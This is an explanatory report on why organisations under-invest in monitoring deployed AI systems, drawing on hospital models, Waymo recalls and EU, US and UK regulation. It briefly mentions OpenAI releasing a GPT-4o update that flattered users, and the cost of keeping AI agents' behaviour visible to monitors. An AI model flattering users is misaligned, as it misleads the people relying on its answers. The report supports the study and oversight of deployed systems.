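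To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work. A period without incidents is not evidence of that while the cars are off the freeway. There were eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every four or five days. If the whole fleet went back with the fault uncorrected, the chance of two weeks without an incident would be about 5%. A test fleet driving a tenth as far each week would need about 20 incident-free weeks to provide the same evidence, and longer if incidents come in clusters, as they did in April and May.

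Waymo's problem with school buses is another reason not to assume that a repair has worked. In September 2025, the company's field monitoring found that a car had slowed for a stopped school bus and then driven on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released on 20 August, 33 days before the incident. Waymo released the corrected version on 5 November, 44 days after the incident. A year later, Claims Journal reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. More cars and closer attention could partly explain why most came later, but the continuing violations show that the fault had not gone away.

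### Retraining and testing the repair

Retraining a model on recent data suits only some causes of a fall in accuracy. It would not have restored the missing images at Mayo. In Toronto, saving the images in the old file format fixed most of the kidney model's failure before anyone retrained it. Retraining on faulty inputs can also build the fault into the new model, which may then fail once somebody repairs the data feed.

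Even when the inputs are sound, a model retrained on recent records can learn the wrong patterns because treatment has changed some of the outcomes. There may also be too few new cases to learn from. If a new infection causes 20 deteriorations a month at the invented hospital, three months of records contain only 60 examples.

Retraining can also shift errors from one group to another. Suppose it brings the hospital's overall recall back to 80%, but recall for patients with kidney disease falls from 80% to 50%. These patients account for only ten of the 100 deteriorations a month, so an improvement of about three points among everyone else would offset the loss in the overall figure.

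For this reason, every repair requires testing the model on the whole task, including the groups and measures that were fine before. The quickest test is to run the repaired model on logged inputs from recent months, including patients the faulty version missed but excluding cases used for retraining. A silent trial on current patients then checks the live data feed. To tell a recall of 80% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, the hospital needs about 160 labelled deteriorations. Collecting them takes about seven weeks if the hospital labels every deterioration, or about eight months if it labels one in five.

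During a seven-week trial, the faulty version would miss about 16 extra patients. The hospital could instead deploy the repair once it passes the tests on logged cases, then keep measuring its performance with the old version ready to restore. This is reasonable for a small change to a threshold but riskier for a retrained model, which may make new errors. Some regulators can approve certain changes in advance, which shortens the decision stage but not the tests.

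If no repair works, the hospital should retire the model. Mayo retired its prostate algorithm, which freed computing capacity and removed the risk of confusing it with a similar model already in use. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence on how hospitals retire models in routine practice. A hospital may keep a poorly performing model because no single event forces a decision, which may be why so many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model after a better version came out.

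## Why organisations invest less in monitoring than in launch

Testing and monitoring use much the same money, data and staff, so a general shortage of these should reduce both. This seems to happen at independent American hospitals, which do relatively little of either. Whatever causes organisations to invest less in monitoring than in testing must therefore affect monitoring more.

Most of the evidence about causes comes from asking people who run AI systems. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops at NIST named weak incentives, high costs and a lack of trained staff as obstacles. The workshops show what informed people believe, but not how often each obstacle stops an organisation from monitoring.

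### Nothing stops when monitoring lapses

Someone usually has to approve a launch and wants to see test results first. If the invented hospital's committee requires a recall of 75% and the model reaches only 65%, the team has to fix the model before launching it. Everyone who wants the launch therefore wants the test done. This pressure disappears after the launch. If the analyst who runs the monthly check takes another job, the model keeps raising alerts, and nobody has to approve its continued use without the check.

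*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts, nearly all in the United States. One described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. An informatics chief at a large academic hospital said that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the hospital started by asking for one check a year.

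Drugs and medical devices offer a useful comparison. A regulator can refuse to approve a product until the company finishes its trials, but when it requires a further study after approval, the company is already selling the product. If companies finish the trials but neglect the later studies, the threat of a blocked launch probably matters a great deal. The comparison isn't perfect, because a later study can also run late for innocent reasons, such as patients having less reason to join when they can get the product without it.

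A hospital could create the same pressure for monitoring by giving each model's approval an expiry date, so that the model switches off unless someone presents recent results. This takes little effort to set up, so if hospitals know about it and don't do it, the missing deadline can't be the whole explanation. Approval before launch is also a weaker check than it looks, because the people who want to launch can overrule a warning. OpenAI did this when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off.

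*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that state what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what that person should do. Stanford Health Care uses the results to help decide whether to update, modify or retire a system.

### Averted failures earn no credit

A launch gives its team something to show, but successful monitoring often leaves no visible result. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this lack of visible results can drive out useful work. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications.

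In Repenning and Sterman's model, the capability trap starts when a team falls behind its targets. The team can work harder, or it can spend time on maintenance and improvement so that each later hour produces more. Cutting maintenance frees time at once, but the damage appears only after a delay. Until then, output rises and the cut looks like a success. Breakdowns then increase, and repairs leave even less time for maintenance.

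Managers can draw the wrong lesson when pressure produces more work. Suppose a manager demands six more hours of work a week from each person. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees only the six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and applies more pressure the next time.

The same could happen at the invented hospital if its data team dropped monitoring to launch more models. Suppose faults arise at random, once every two years on average. The team would have a 61% chance of a year without a new fault, so the decision would probably look right. If a fault did arise, the team might not notice it without monitoring.

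The best evidence that organisations can escape the trap comes from factories. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its equipment was available 10% to 15% less. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* reports that maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

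At a BP oil refinery in Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, before the benefits arrived. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. According to Repenning and Sterman, people on the team had known for eight years what was wrong and how to fix it.

These cases make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how much of the shortfall in AI monitoring it explains. The plants that adopted the programme may have had better managers to begin with. A hospital would also have even less chance than a factory to learn from its mistake, because a fall in a model's recall is less obvious than a broken pump. But monitoring that catches a fault does produce something to show, such as an alarm, a date and a repair. Monitoring is harder to defend after a year like the Amsterdam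 blood culture team's, in which the checks found nothing to fix.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people who work with machine learning. About three-quarters of those who monitored their systems had met problems in live use, compared with nearly half of those who did not. Organisations may start monitoring only after a visible failure, as one would expect if prevention earns no credit. But monitoring also reveals problems that people who don't monitor miss, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

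Competition makes a launch even more attractive. Several people whom Owens and colleagues interviewed said hospitals feared being "left behind", and participants in NIST's workshop complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even where mistakes could do great harm. Vadlamani and colleagues argue, though they do not measure it, that AI companies compete on rapid releases and on scores in well-known tests, which leaves less attention for long-term oversight.

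Competition could lead a company to cut testing as well as monitoring, but it probably affects monitoring more. Test scores help to sell a new model, while a monthly report that an old model still works doesn't. Customers can change this by asking for monitoring. One workshop participant said that without such demand, developers had no incentive to build monitoring, because customers would not pay for the extra feature.

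### Costs that recur and build up

An organisation pays for a launch once, but it pays for monitoring for as long as the system is in use. The number of posts it needs for monitoring is:

*posts = launches per year × years in use × share of a post per system*

Suppose an organisation launches ten systems a year, retires none, and needs a fifth of a full-time post to monitor each one. After five years it has 50 systems and needs ten posts to monitor them. If each launch takes half a post, launch work needs five posts every year.

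| End of year | Systems in use | Posts needed for launches | Posts needed for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

A manager who keeps the two monitoring posts from the first year has not cut staff, but each system now gets a fifth of the monitoring time it had. If a full-time post is 1,800 hours a year, the time for each system drops from 360 hours to 72. Restoring the 360 hours would take ten posts, or six if the organisation retired every system after three years. Retiring old systems is therefore one way to reduce the cost of monitoring, although hospitals often keep models for years after a better one appears.

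Careful monitoring could plausibly take a fifth of a post. In the invented hospital, a doctor who reads the notes of 160 unflagged patients a month, at ten minutes each, spends 320 hours a year on one model. That doesn't include repairing data feeds or investigating alarms. A weekly count of how often the model runs takes almost no time once someone has set it up.

Published figures on the real costs of monitoring are rare. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reported in January 2025 that Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models, or about 58 hours per model. At that rate, a yearly audit of 17 models, the number of imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, would take about 980 hours, or a little over half of one full-time job. Monthly audits would need more than six full-time staff, unless reusing earlier work made later audits quicker.

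The 115 hours amount to less than three weeks of full-time work by one person, so most of the eight to ten months must have gone on something else. Staff may have been fitting the audits around other duties or waiting for data. If so, more money for analysts would shorten the process only if it also removed the waiting. A participant in the NIST workshops similarly complained of slow approvals, saying that months could pass before an organisation cleared a field study exempt from full ethical review, or before a new employee could start work.

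Naveed and colleagues asked people who monitored their systems what made it hard. The most common answer, at 40%, was extra work and cost, including false alarms, computing, storage and paying experts for labels. Another 31% of answers were about setting up the monitoring, and 21% were about connecting it to existing systems. Only 8% were about missing labels and other data problems, which is surprising because accuracy checks depend heavily on labels. Perhaps many of these teams mainly track things that need no labels, such as response times.

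These percentages come from only about 31 people, the 34% of participants who answered the question. More importantly, the question went only to people who already monitored, not to the 23% who did not, so the answers show what makes monitoring burdensome but not what prevents it.

Monitoring costs don't always grow with use. A chatbot company that wants to know the overall rate of bad answers needs about as many graded conversations for ten million users as for one million, because the estimate's accuracy depends on sample size. Costs rise when the company also wants to find rare faults or check each small group of users. It could cost still more to monitor agents. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that, to keep agents' behaviour visible, developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" in the form of a slightly worse model or a more expensive way of running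 one.

### When the harm falls on someone else

An organisation can decline to monitor even when monitoring is worth more than it costs. Suppose a system develops a serious fault once in two years, and each fault does $50,000 of harm a month. Monitoring finds each fault eight months sooner. The yearly benefit is:

*0.5 faults × 8 months × $50,000 = $200,000*

Suppose monitoring costs an organisation $120,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $80,000. If the organisation bears only 40% of that harm, through extra treatment costs and lost business, while patients, their families and insurers bear the rest, monitoring saves the organisation only $80,000. It would therefore lose $40,000 a year by monitoring. It would have to bear at least 60% of the harm to avoid a loss.

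A launch has less of this problem because the organisation itself gets much of the benefit of a new system. Testing before launch also protects other people, but an organisation that wants to launch has to do it if someone insists on the results.

The result depends on figures that few organisations know. If each audit took as long as Stanford's and staff time cost $100 an hour, monthly audits would cost $69,000 a year. At that price, the hypothetical organisation would gain $11,000 a year by monitoring, even though it bears only 40% of the harm. If serious faults came once every four years instead of every two, monitoring at $120,000 a year wouldn't be worth the cost even to society as a whole.

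An organisation that doesn't monitor is also likely to underestimate how often faults occur. If it had three faults in six years but noticed only one, it would estimate the total yearly benefit of monitoring at about $67,000 instead of $200,000. It would then decide against monitoring even if it bore all of the harm, and it would have to monitor for a while to discover that monitoring was worthwhile.

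Some of the NIST participants made the same point. One saw a lack of requirements, or of incentives more generally, for developers and deployers to worry about harm to other people. The example shows how this could lead to too little monitoring, but nobody has measured what share of the harm from a faulty AI system falls on the organisation that runs it.

### When nobody owns the job

Monitoring often needs the developer's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of what happened to patients. Each can reasonably expect the other to do the work. Before a launch, somebody usually leads the project and has to get both sides to do their part, but that person may move on once the system is running.

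Owens and colleagues found a similar problem inside individual hospitals and call it a responsibility vacuum. A machine learning researcher told them that checking on a deployed model was not a researcher's role, and that hospital IT teams already had too much old software to look after. Another interviewee agreed that IT departments were too busy "keeping the lights on". Doctors are often supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but a legal expert compared relying on doctors alone to sending every player except the goalkeeper off the field.

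The problem also occurs outside hospitals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of work by researchers and practitioners, lists fragmented ownership, isolated expertise and unclear accountability among the obstacles to monitoring.

The American hospital survey is consistent with this explanation. The gap between accuracy checks and monitoring was far wider among customers of the leading records vendor than among other hospitals, perhaps because those customers leave monitoring to the vendor. But the vendor may also have made accuracy checks unusually easy, which would widen the gap even if no one neglected monitoring.

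Sharing the work could make monitoring cheaper. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model, and monitoring it alone would cost each hospital $120,000 a year but bring only $80,000 in benefits. If the vendor could monitor all ten for $500,000, each hospital could pay $50,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. However, a hospital that expected to hear about faults anyway might refuse to pay and leave the cost to the other nine. The vendor would also mainly find faults that all ten hospitals share, such as a bad software update, and could miss a broken data feed at one of them.

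Naming one responsible person is a simpler remedy. Someone interviewed by Owens and colleagues pointed to American hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director to oversee their tests, including tests that the FDA has approved and other hospitals have validated. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a November 2026 brief from the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, proposes separate responsibilities for AI for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations.

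But clearly assigning responsibility for monitoring doesn't provide the time or money to do it. If the hospital puts its head of IT in charge but adds no staff, monitoring may still not happen.

### Finding a fault can create liability

A hospital that measures its model's recall every month creates a record. If recall falls and the hospital responds slowly, a patient's lawyer can use that record to show that the hospital knew about the decline. If the hospital never measured recall, the patient may not discover that the model was involved. A legal expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues thought that causation would be very hard to prove, because patients were already ill when they arrived.

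Suppose the organisation in the earlier example could monitor for $60,000 a year. It would gain $80,000 in avoided harm and come out $20,000 ahead. Now suppose each fault it finds leads to $100,000 in legal claims that nobody would otherwise have brought. With one fault every two years, the claims would cost it $50,000 a year, so monitoring would leave it $30,000 worse off. The claims move money from the organisation to the people it harmed, so monitoring is still worth as much to society as before.

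Testing before launch carries less of this risk. If the hospital finds a fault and fixes it before using the model, it has harmed no patients and has nobody to compensate.

Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals have reasons to remain ignorant of their models' failures, and they call this strategic ignorance. Their interviews support only part of this claim. Interviewees said that people knew about bias and declining performance but pressed ahead for fear of falling behind. None of those quoted said that a hospital avoided monitoring to escape liability, and that part of the argument relies mainly on earlier research on other institutions' behaviour. Participants at the NIST workshops similarly said that people have few incentives to report incidents and that some have reasons to hide unfavourable information.

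Liability can also encourage monitoring. A hospital that finds a fault eight months sooner harms fewer people who could sue. A court might also decide that a careful hospital would have checked, and legal penalties for failing to monitor would add to the incentive. The net effect depends on how courts treat a hospital that found a fault compared with one that never looked.

### Methods and trained staff are scarce

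Monitoring has fewer settled methods than pre-launch testing, for which a standard measure and a set of labelled cases are usually available. NIST's participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also worried that teams would measure whatever was easiest to collect. El Arab and colleagues want researchers to work out which measurements should trigger action, and how to check calibration and small patient groups when labels are late or few.

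In interviews, people who run models describe similar difficulties. According to Naveed and colleagues' summary of *A Human-Centric Take on Model Monitoring* (2022), 13 practitioners in fields including finance, healthcare and hiring found drift detection unreliable, had trouble adapting monitoring tools to their own field, and worried about sending private data to an outside supplier. Naveed and colleagues also summarise *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), in which 18 engineers described running models as repetitive manual teamwork, with much of the effort going into investigating alerts and tracing rare errors.

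Tools could reduce this work. When Naveed and colleagues asked what to improve, the most common choice was automatic setup of monitoring (19%), followed by better monitoring of performance (18%). Even with good tools, someone still has to decide which alarm thresholds suit a particular hospital and investigate alarms.

Trained people are also hard to find and keep. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit, describes linking a model's predictions to what later happens to patients as resource-intensive, but ultimately the best way to find out whether the model helps. One interviewee told Owens and colleagues that academic hospitals could afford only junior engineers, who left for better-paid jobs once they had learned the work. Turnover hurts monitoring more than testing, because a test usually ends before the person running it leaves. If analysts stay for two years on average,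 a model in use for six years will have about three of them in turn, and the checks could stop at each handover.

Apart from turnover, the shortage affects testing as well as monitoring. Robert Califf, who then headed the FDA, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use, according to KFF Health News. That seems too pessimistic given what Mayo and Stanford have done, but if it were true of most hospitals, they would struggle with both testing and monitoring. The shortage is a good explanation for hospitals that do little of either, but a weaker one for hospitals that test nearly all of their models and monitor fewer.

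### When spending less on monitoring makes sense

Organisations may be right to spend less on monitoring than on launch, since the two need not require equal amounts. The survey of American hospitals found only a modest gap between them.

Testing can prevent harm that monitoring would only detect. Suppose a model that recommends drug doses has a fault that would kill one patient in 1,000. In a hospital that uses it to treat 2,000 patients a month, the fault would kill about two in the first month. A test on 5,000 past cases would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one dangerous dose, and if the testers recognised it, they could fix the fault before anyone died. Unless a person reviews every dose first, even excellent monitoring can detect the fault only after a patient has received a dangerous dose. It therefore makes sense to spend heavily on testing when the harm is severe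 and can't be undone.

Low-stakes systems don't need expensive monitoring either. Suppose a faulty appointment scheduler costs $2,000 a month in wasted time, and monitoring would catch one such fault every two years, eight months sooner than otherwise. Monitoring would then save only $8,000 a year. A weekly count of bookings and a way for staff to complain would probably be enough.

The case for monitoring also weakens if a system is very stable. If it has one serious fault in ten years, the benefit of monitoring, using the earlier figures for harm, is $40,000 a year, a third of the $120,000 cost. But an organisation can't know that a system is stable without watching it for a while. A sensible plan might be to check often in the first year and less often later, with extra checks after any update.

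Staged release also makes it harder to compare spending on monitoring with spending on launch. A company that gives a new version to 1% of its users, measures the results and then expands the release is monitoring a system in real use, but it may record the expense as part of the launch. Its spending on monitoring could therefore be higher than its budget shows.

Staged release can't replace later monitoring, however. The server change that sharply worsened Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 came after the model was in general use. A small first stage also produces little evidence. If the invented hospital starts with a tenth of its patients, it will see only ten deteriorations a month, too few to reveal a ten-point fall in recall quickly.

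### Evidence that would separate the causes

These causes can operate together, and each needs a different remedy. A hospital that avoids monitoring because it fears lawsuits won't start monitoring if it is offered free software. The table lists what we would expect to see if each cause were present.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Nothing stops when monitoring lapses | Monitoring rises when a model's approval expires unless someone presents recent results |
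| Averted failures earn no credit | Managers cut monitoring after quiet years more often than after years in which it caught a fault |
| Costs recur and build up | Hours of monitoring per model fall as the number of models grows |
| Others bear the harm | Organisations monitor more when they have to pay for more of the harm |
| Nobody owns the job | Monitoring rises when a contract or policy names a responsible person, even with no extra money |
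| Finding a fault creates liability | Monitoring rises when the law stops claimants from using its results in court |
| Methods and staff are scarce | Monitoring rises when someone supplies tools and trained people, even if incentives stay the same |

Comparing hospitals that build their own models with hospitals that buy them could mislead. Those that build probably have more specialists, so if they also monitor more, the reason could be either clear ownership or better staffing. Comparing bought and home-built models within the same hospital would largely remove that problem. A hospital group could go further by giving expiry dates to a random half of its models, then counting how many in each half had an accuracy check over the next two years.

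Budgets and staff records would be more informative than opinions. They could show whether a hospital reduced its monitoring hours after a quiet year, after a key employee left, or after a burst of new launches. A cheaper first step would be to ask people who don't monitor their systems why they don't, since Naveed and colleagues asked only people who do monitor about the difficulties.

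## What the law requires after release

Most laws on monitoring require someone to watch the system, keep records and report serious harm, but if nobody does, the system stays in use until a regulator finds out and acts. A stronger law could make every approval expire unless somebody presents recent results.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws, and its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI in a product covered by those laws is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an outside check before sale. The invented hospital's model would probably count as a medical device and fall under Annex I. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

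Five articles cover most of what happens after release.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and warn the developer and the authorities of risks |
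| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Keeping logs for only six months can be too short. If a model predicts death within six months, a hospital could delete its predictions just as it learns which were right. Article 26, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes six months a minimum and requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so this hospital should keep its logs for longer, but it has to work that out for itself.

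Article 72 leaves even more to judgement. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, requires monitoring that is "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but sets no measure, frequency or alarm threshold. The developer must gather relevant data, which may come from deployers, but the article does not list the outcomes that a deployer such as a hospital must share. Police forces and other law-enforcement deployers can withhold sensitive operational data.

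Deployers, such as hospitals, must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also suspend use and tell the developer and the authority, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The developer usually has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days if the incident is among the most widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

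A fall in recall from 80% to 70% would not by itself be a serious incident. The developer has to report once it finds a causal link between the system and a harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Either can be hard to establish for a single patient. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

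In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
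| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |

The law has formally required developers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents since August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives for incident reports. But these duties seem to apply to almost no one yet, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system and those that monitoring is meant to check compliance with.

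An exemption for older systems further limits the Act's reach. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. On the most natural reading, the exemption covers Articles 72 and 73 too. It also covers new copies of the same design, so a vendor that first sells the hospital's model in July 2028 could still sell it in 2031 with no duty under the Act to monitor it. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

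The exemption fits poorly with how models fail, since a model can get worse with no change to its design. It may also discourage repairs. A vendor that redesigns a model to fix a fault must then meet all the requirements for a high-risk system, including a new assessment before sale. The vendor could prefer a small patch that leaves the design unchanged and so keeps the exemption.

The change to the monitoring plan also weakens the Act. The original text required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template listing what each plan must contain. The amended text calls for guidance with a template that developers may ignore. This guidance is due only three months before the first postponed duties begin. The stated reason is to let developers tailor monitoring to their own organisation, which has some merit, since a hiring tool and a system that reads scans need different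 measures. But a developer could write a plan that involves only counting complaints once a year, and an authority would then have to argue that this was out of proportion to the risk.

Some products follow separate rules. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, make parts of the AI Act unnecessary. Those parts could include the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19. The amendments also move machinery out of the Act's main rules, but the Commission must add matching requirements on monitoring and incidents to machinery law by August 2028. Vehicle law covers cars, so Articles 72 and 73 don't apply directly to a robotaxi.

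### Penalties and the AI Office

Breaking the rules for deployers, or most of the rules for developers, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, which matters where most hospitals are public.

The list of breaches that carry these fines omits Articles 72 and 73. A national authority could probably still fine a developer that doesn't monitor, because the Act requires a quality management system that includes monitoring and incident reporting. Developers must also correct a system that breaks the rules, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

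The Commission's AI Office has clearer powers. The amendments put it in charge of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A hospital that rents a chatbot stays under its national authority. The Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep documents, and fine it for breaking any rule in the Act that applies to it. A company that defies an order can face a further penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it delays.

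### General-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. Their main duty after release is to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrections without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent, although a report could still help someone who wants to sue.

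The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15. They also agree to collect information about their models' risks after release and to give independent evaluators access. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign still have to show how they comply with the Act. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

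The code focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It would not have required a report on OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users, or on the bugs that made Claude worse at programming, unless they had led to serious harm.

### Medical devices in the United States

FDA clearance does not expire. Manufacturers must handle complaints and report any harm or malfunctions. The FDA can order further surveillance of some riskier devices, but no general rule requires a manufacturer to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy after clearance.

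A manufacturer can ask for advance approval of future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and the results they must achieve. The vendor of the hospital's model might get permission to retrain it every year, provided that recall stays above 75% overall and in each group of patients. If a retrained version passes, the vendor can release it without a new application, which makes repairs faster. However, the plan does not help when the patients change and the vendor never updates the model.

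In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) describes two ideas from the discussion paper, a framework that rates risk on two axes and a "competency assessment" before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The FDA took comments until 19 October. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, asked for change plans and for holding manufacturers accountable.

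The paper creates no duties. The FDA plans to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and to draft guidance on generative AI during the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even finished guidance would be a recommendation, not a binding rule.

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the agency to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data, which ECRI will use for public dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the hospitals start collecting data only then, full results will come in spring 2028 at the earliest.

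Yesil calls the project a nationwide system that works in real time. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's head, Schabacker, described it more modestly in November, as helping to develop a way to evaluate devices, and gave no budget or timetable. It could supply the counts of uses and errors that incident reports lack, but the hospitals that take part may be unusually good at monitoring, so their results could look better than those elsewhere. The project doesn't let ECRI stop a hospital from using a faulty device, and it doesn't require other hospitals to monitor theirs.

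### Other American rules

Federal agencies have a stricter rule for their own AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use and continued monitoring for poor performance and harm. An agency that can't make a high-impact system comply is supposed to stop using it. But the agency judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

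Banks have had guidance on monitoring models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them to compare predictions with outcomes and review each model at least once a year. The agencies also expected someone independent of a model's builders to check it. The guidance is not law, but examiners can press a bank to fix a weak programme or limit its use of a model. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks they did not have to validate their models every year, and said it was considering wider changes.

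Some states regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws are aimed at disasters, so neither would require anyone to check whether a chatbot's discharge summaries omit allergies. In Congress, three major proposals would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, but none is law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

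### The United Kingdom

Since June 2025, new regulations in Great Britain have required every maker of medical devices, including AI devices, to keep a surveillance plan. They also shortened the usual deadline for reporting a serious incident to 15 days. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 shifting oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use, with conditional authorisation as one result.

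Draft guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), which covers only five AI tools for reading prostate images, shows how conditions might work. Yesil's site reports that the NHS would use the tools in a two-year trial instead of adopting them fully. The trial will work like an expiry date only if the NHS stops using any tool that lacks good results at the end. Otherwise, it will differ little from ordinary approval.

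### Does use stop when monitoring lapses?

The table compares what could end a system's use if whoever should be monitoring it simply stopped.

| Regime | Who should monitor | What could stop use |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most uses in Annex III | Developer and deployer | An authority discovers the lapse and acts |
| EU, products with an outside certifier | Developer and deployer | The certifier suspends or refuses to renew the certificate |
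| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | Developer | The Commission restricts or withdraws the model |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer, mainly through reports of harm | The FDA acts on a known problem |
| US federal agencies | The agency | The agency stops its own use, unless it grants a waiver |
| US banks, under the 2011 guidance | The bank | Examiners press the bank to limit use |
| California's frontier AI law | Developer | No automatic stop, though fines are possible |
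| UK medical devices | Manufacturer | The regulator acts, or a conditional approval ends |

None of these is as strong as an approval with an expiry date. The EU's duty to suspend use applies only if the deployer has reason to suspect danger. If the invented hospital stopped measuring recall in January and the model got worse in March, the hospital would have broken its duty to monitor. But without those measurements, it might have no reason to suspect a risk, and so no duty to suspend the model.

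Outside certification comes closest. Under the AI Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for products in Annex I and four for uses in Annex III, and the certifier carries out audits in between. But the only Annex III uses that currently need a certifier are biometric systems, such as face recognition. Developers of hiring and credit systems assess their own systems, so they have no certificate to renew. Renewal every five years is also a slow check. If recall fell from 80% to 70% just after an assessment and nobody noticed until renewal, 600 more patients would deteriorate without an alert.

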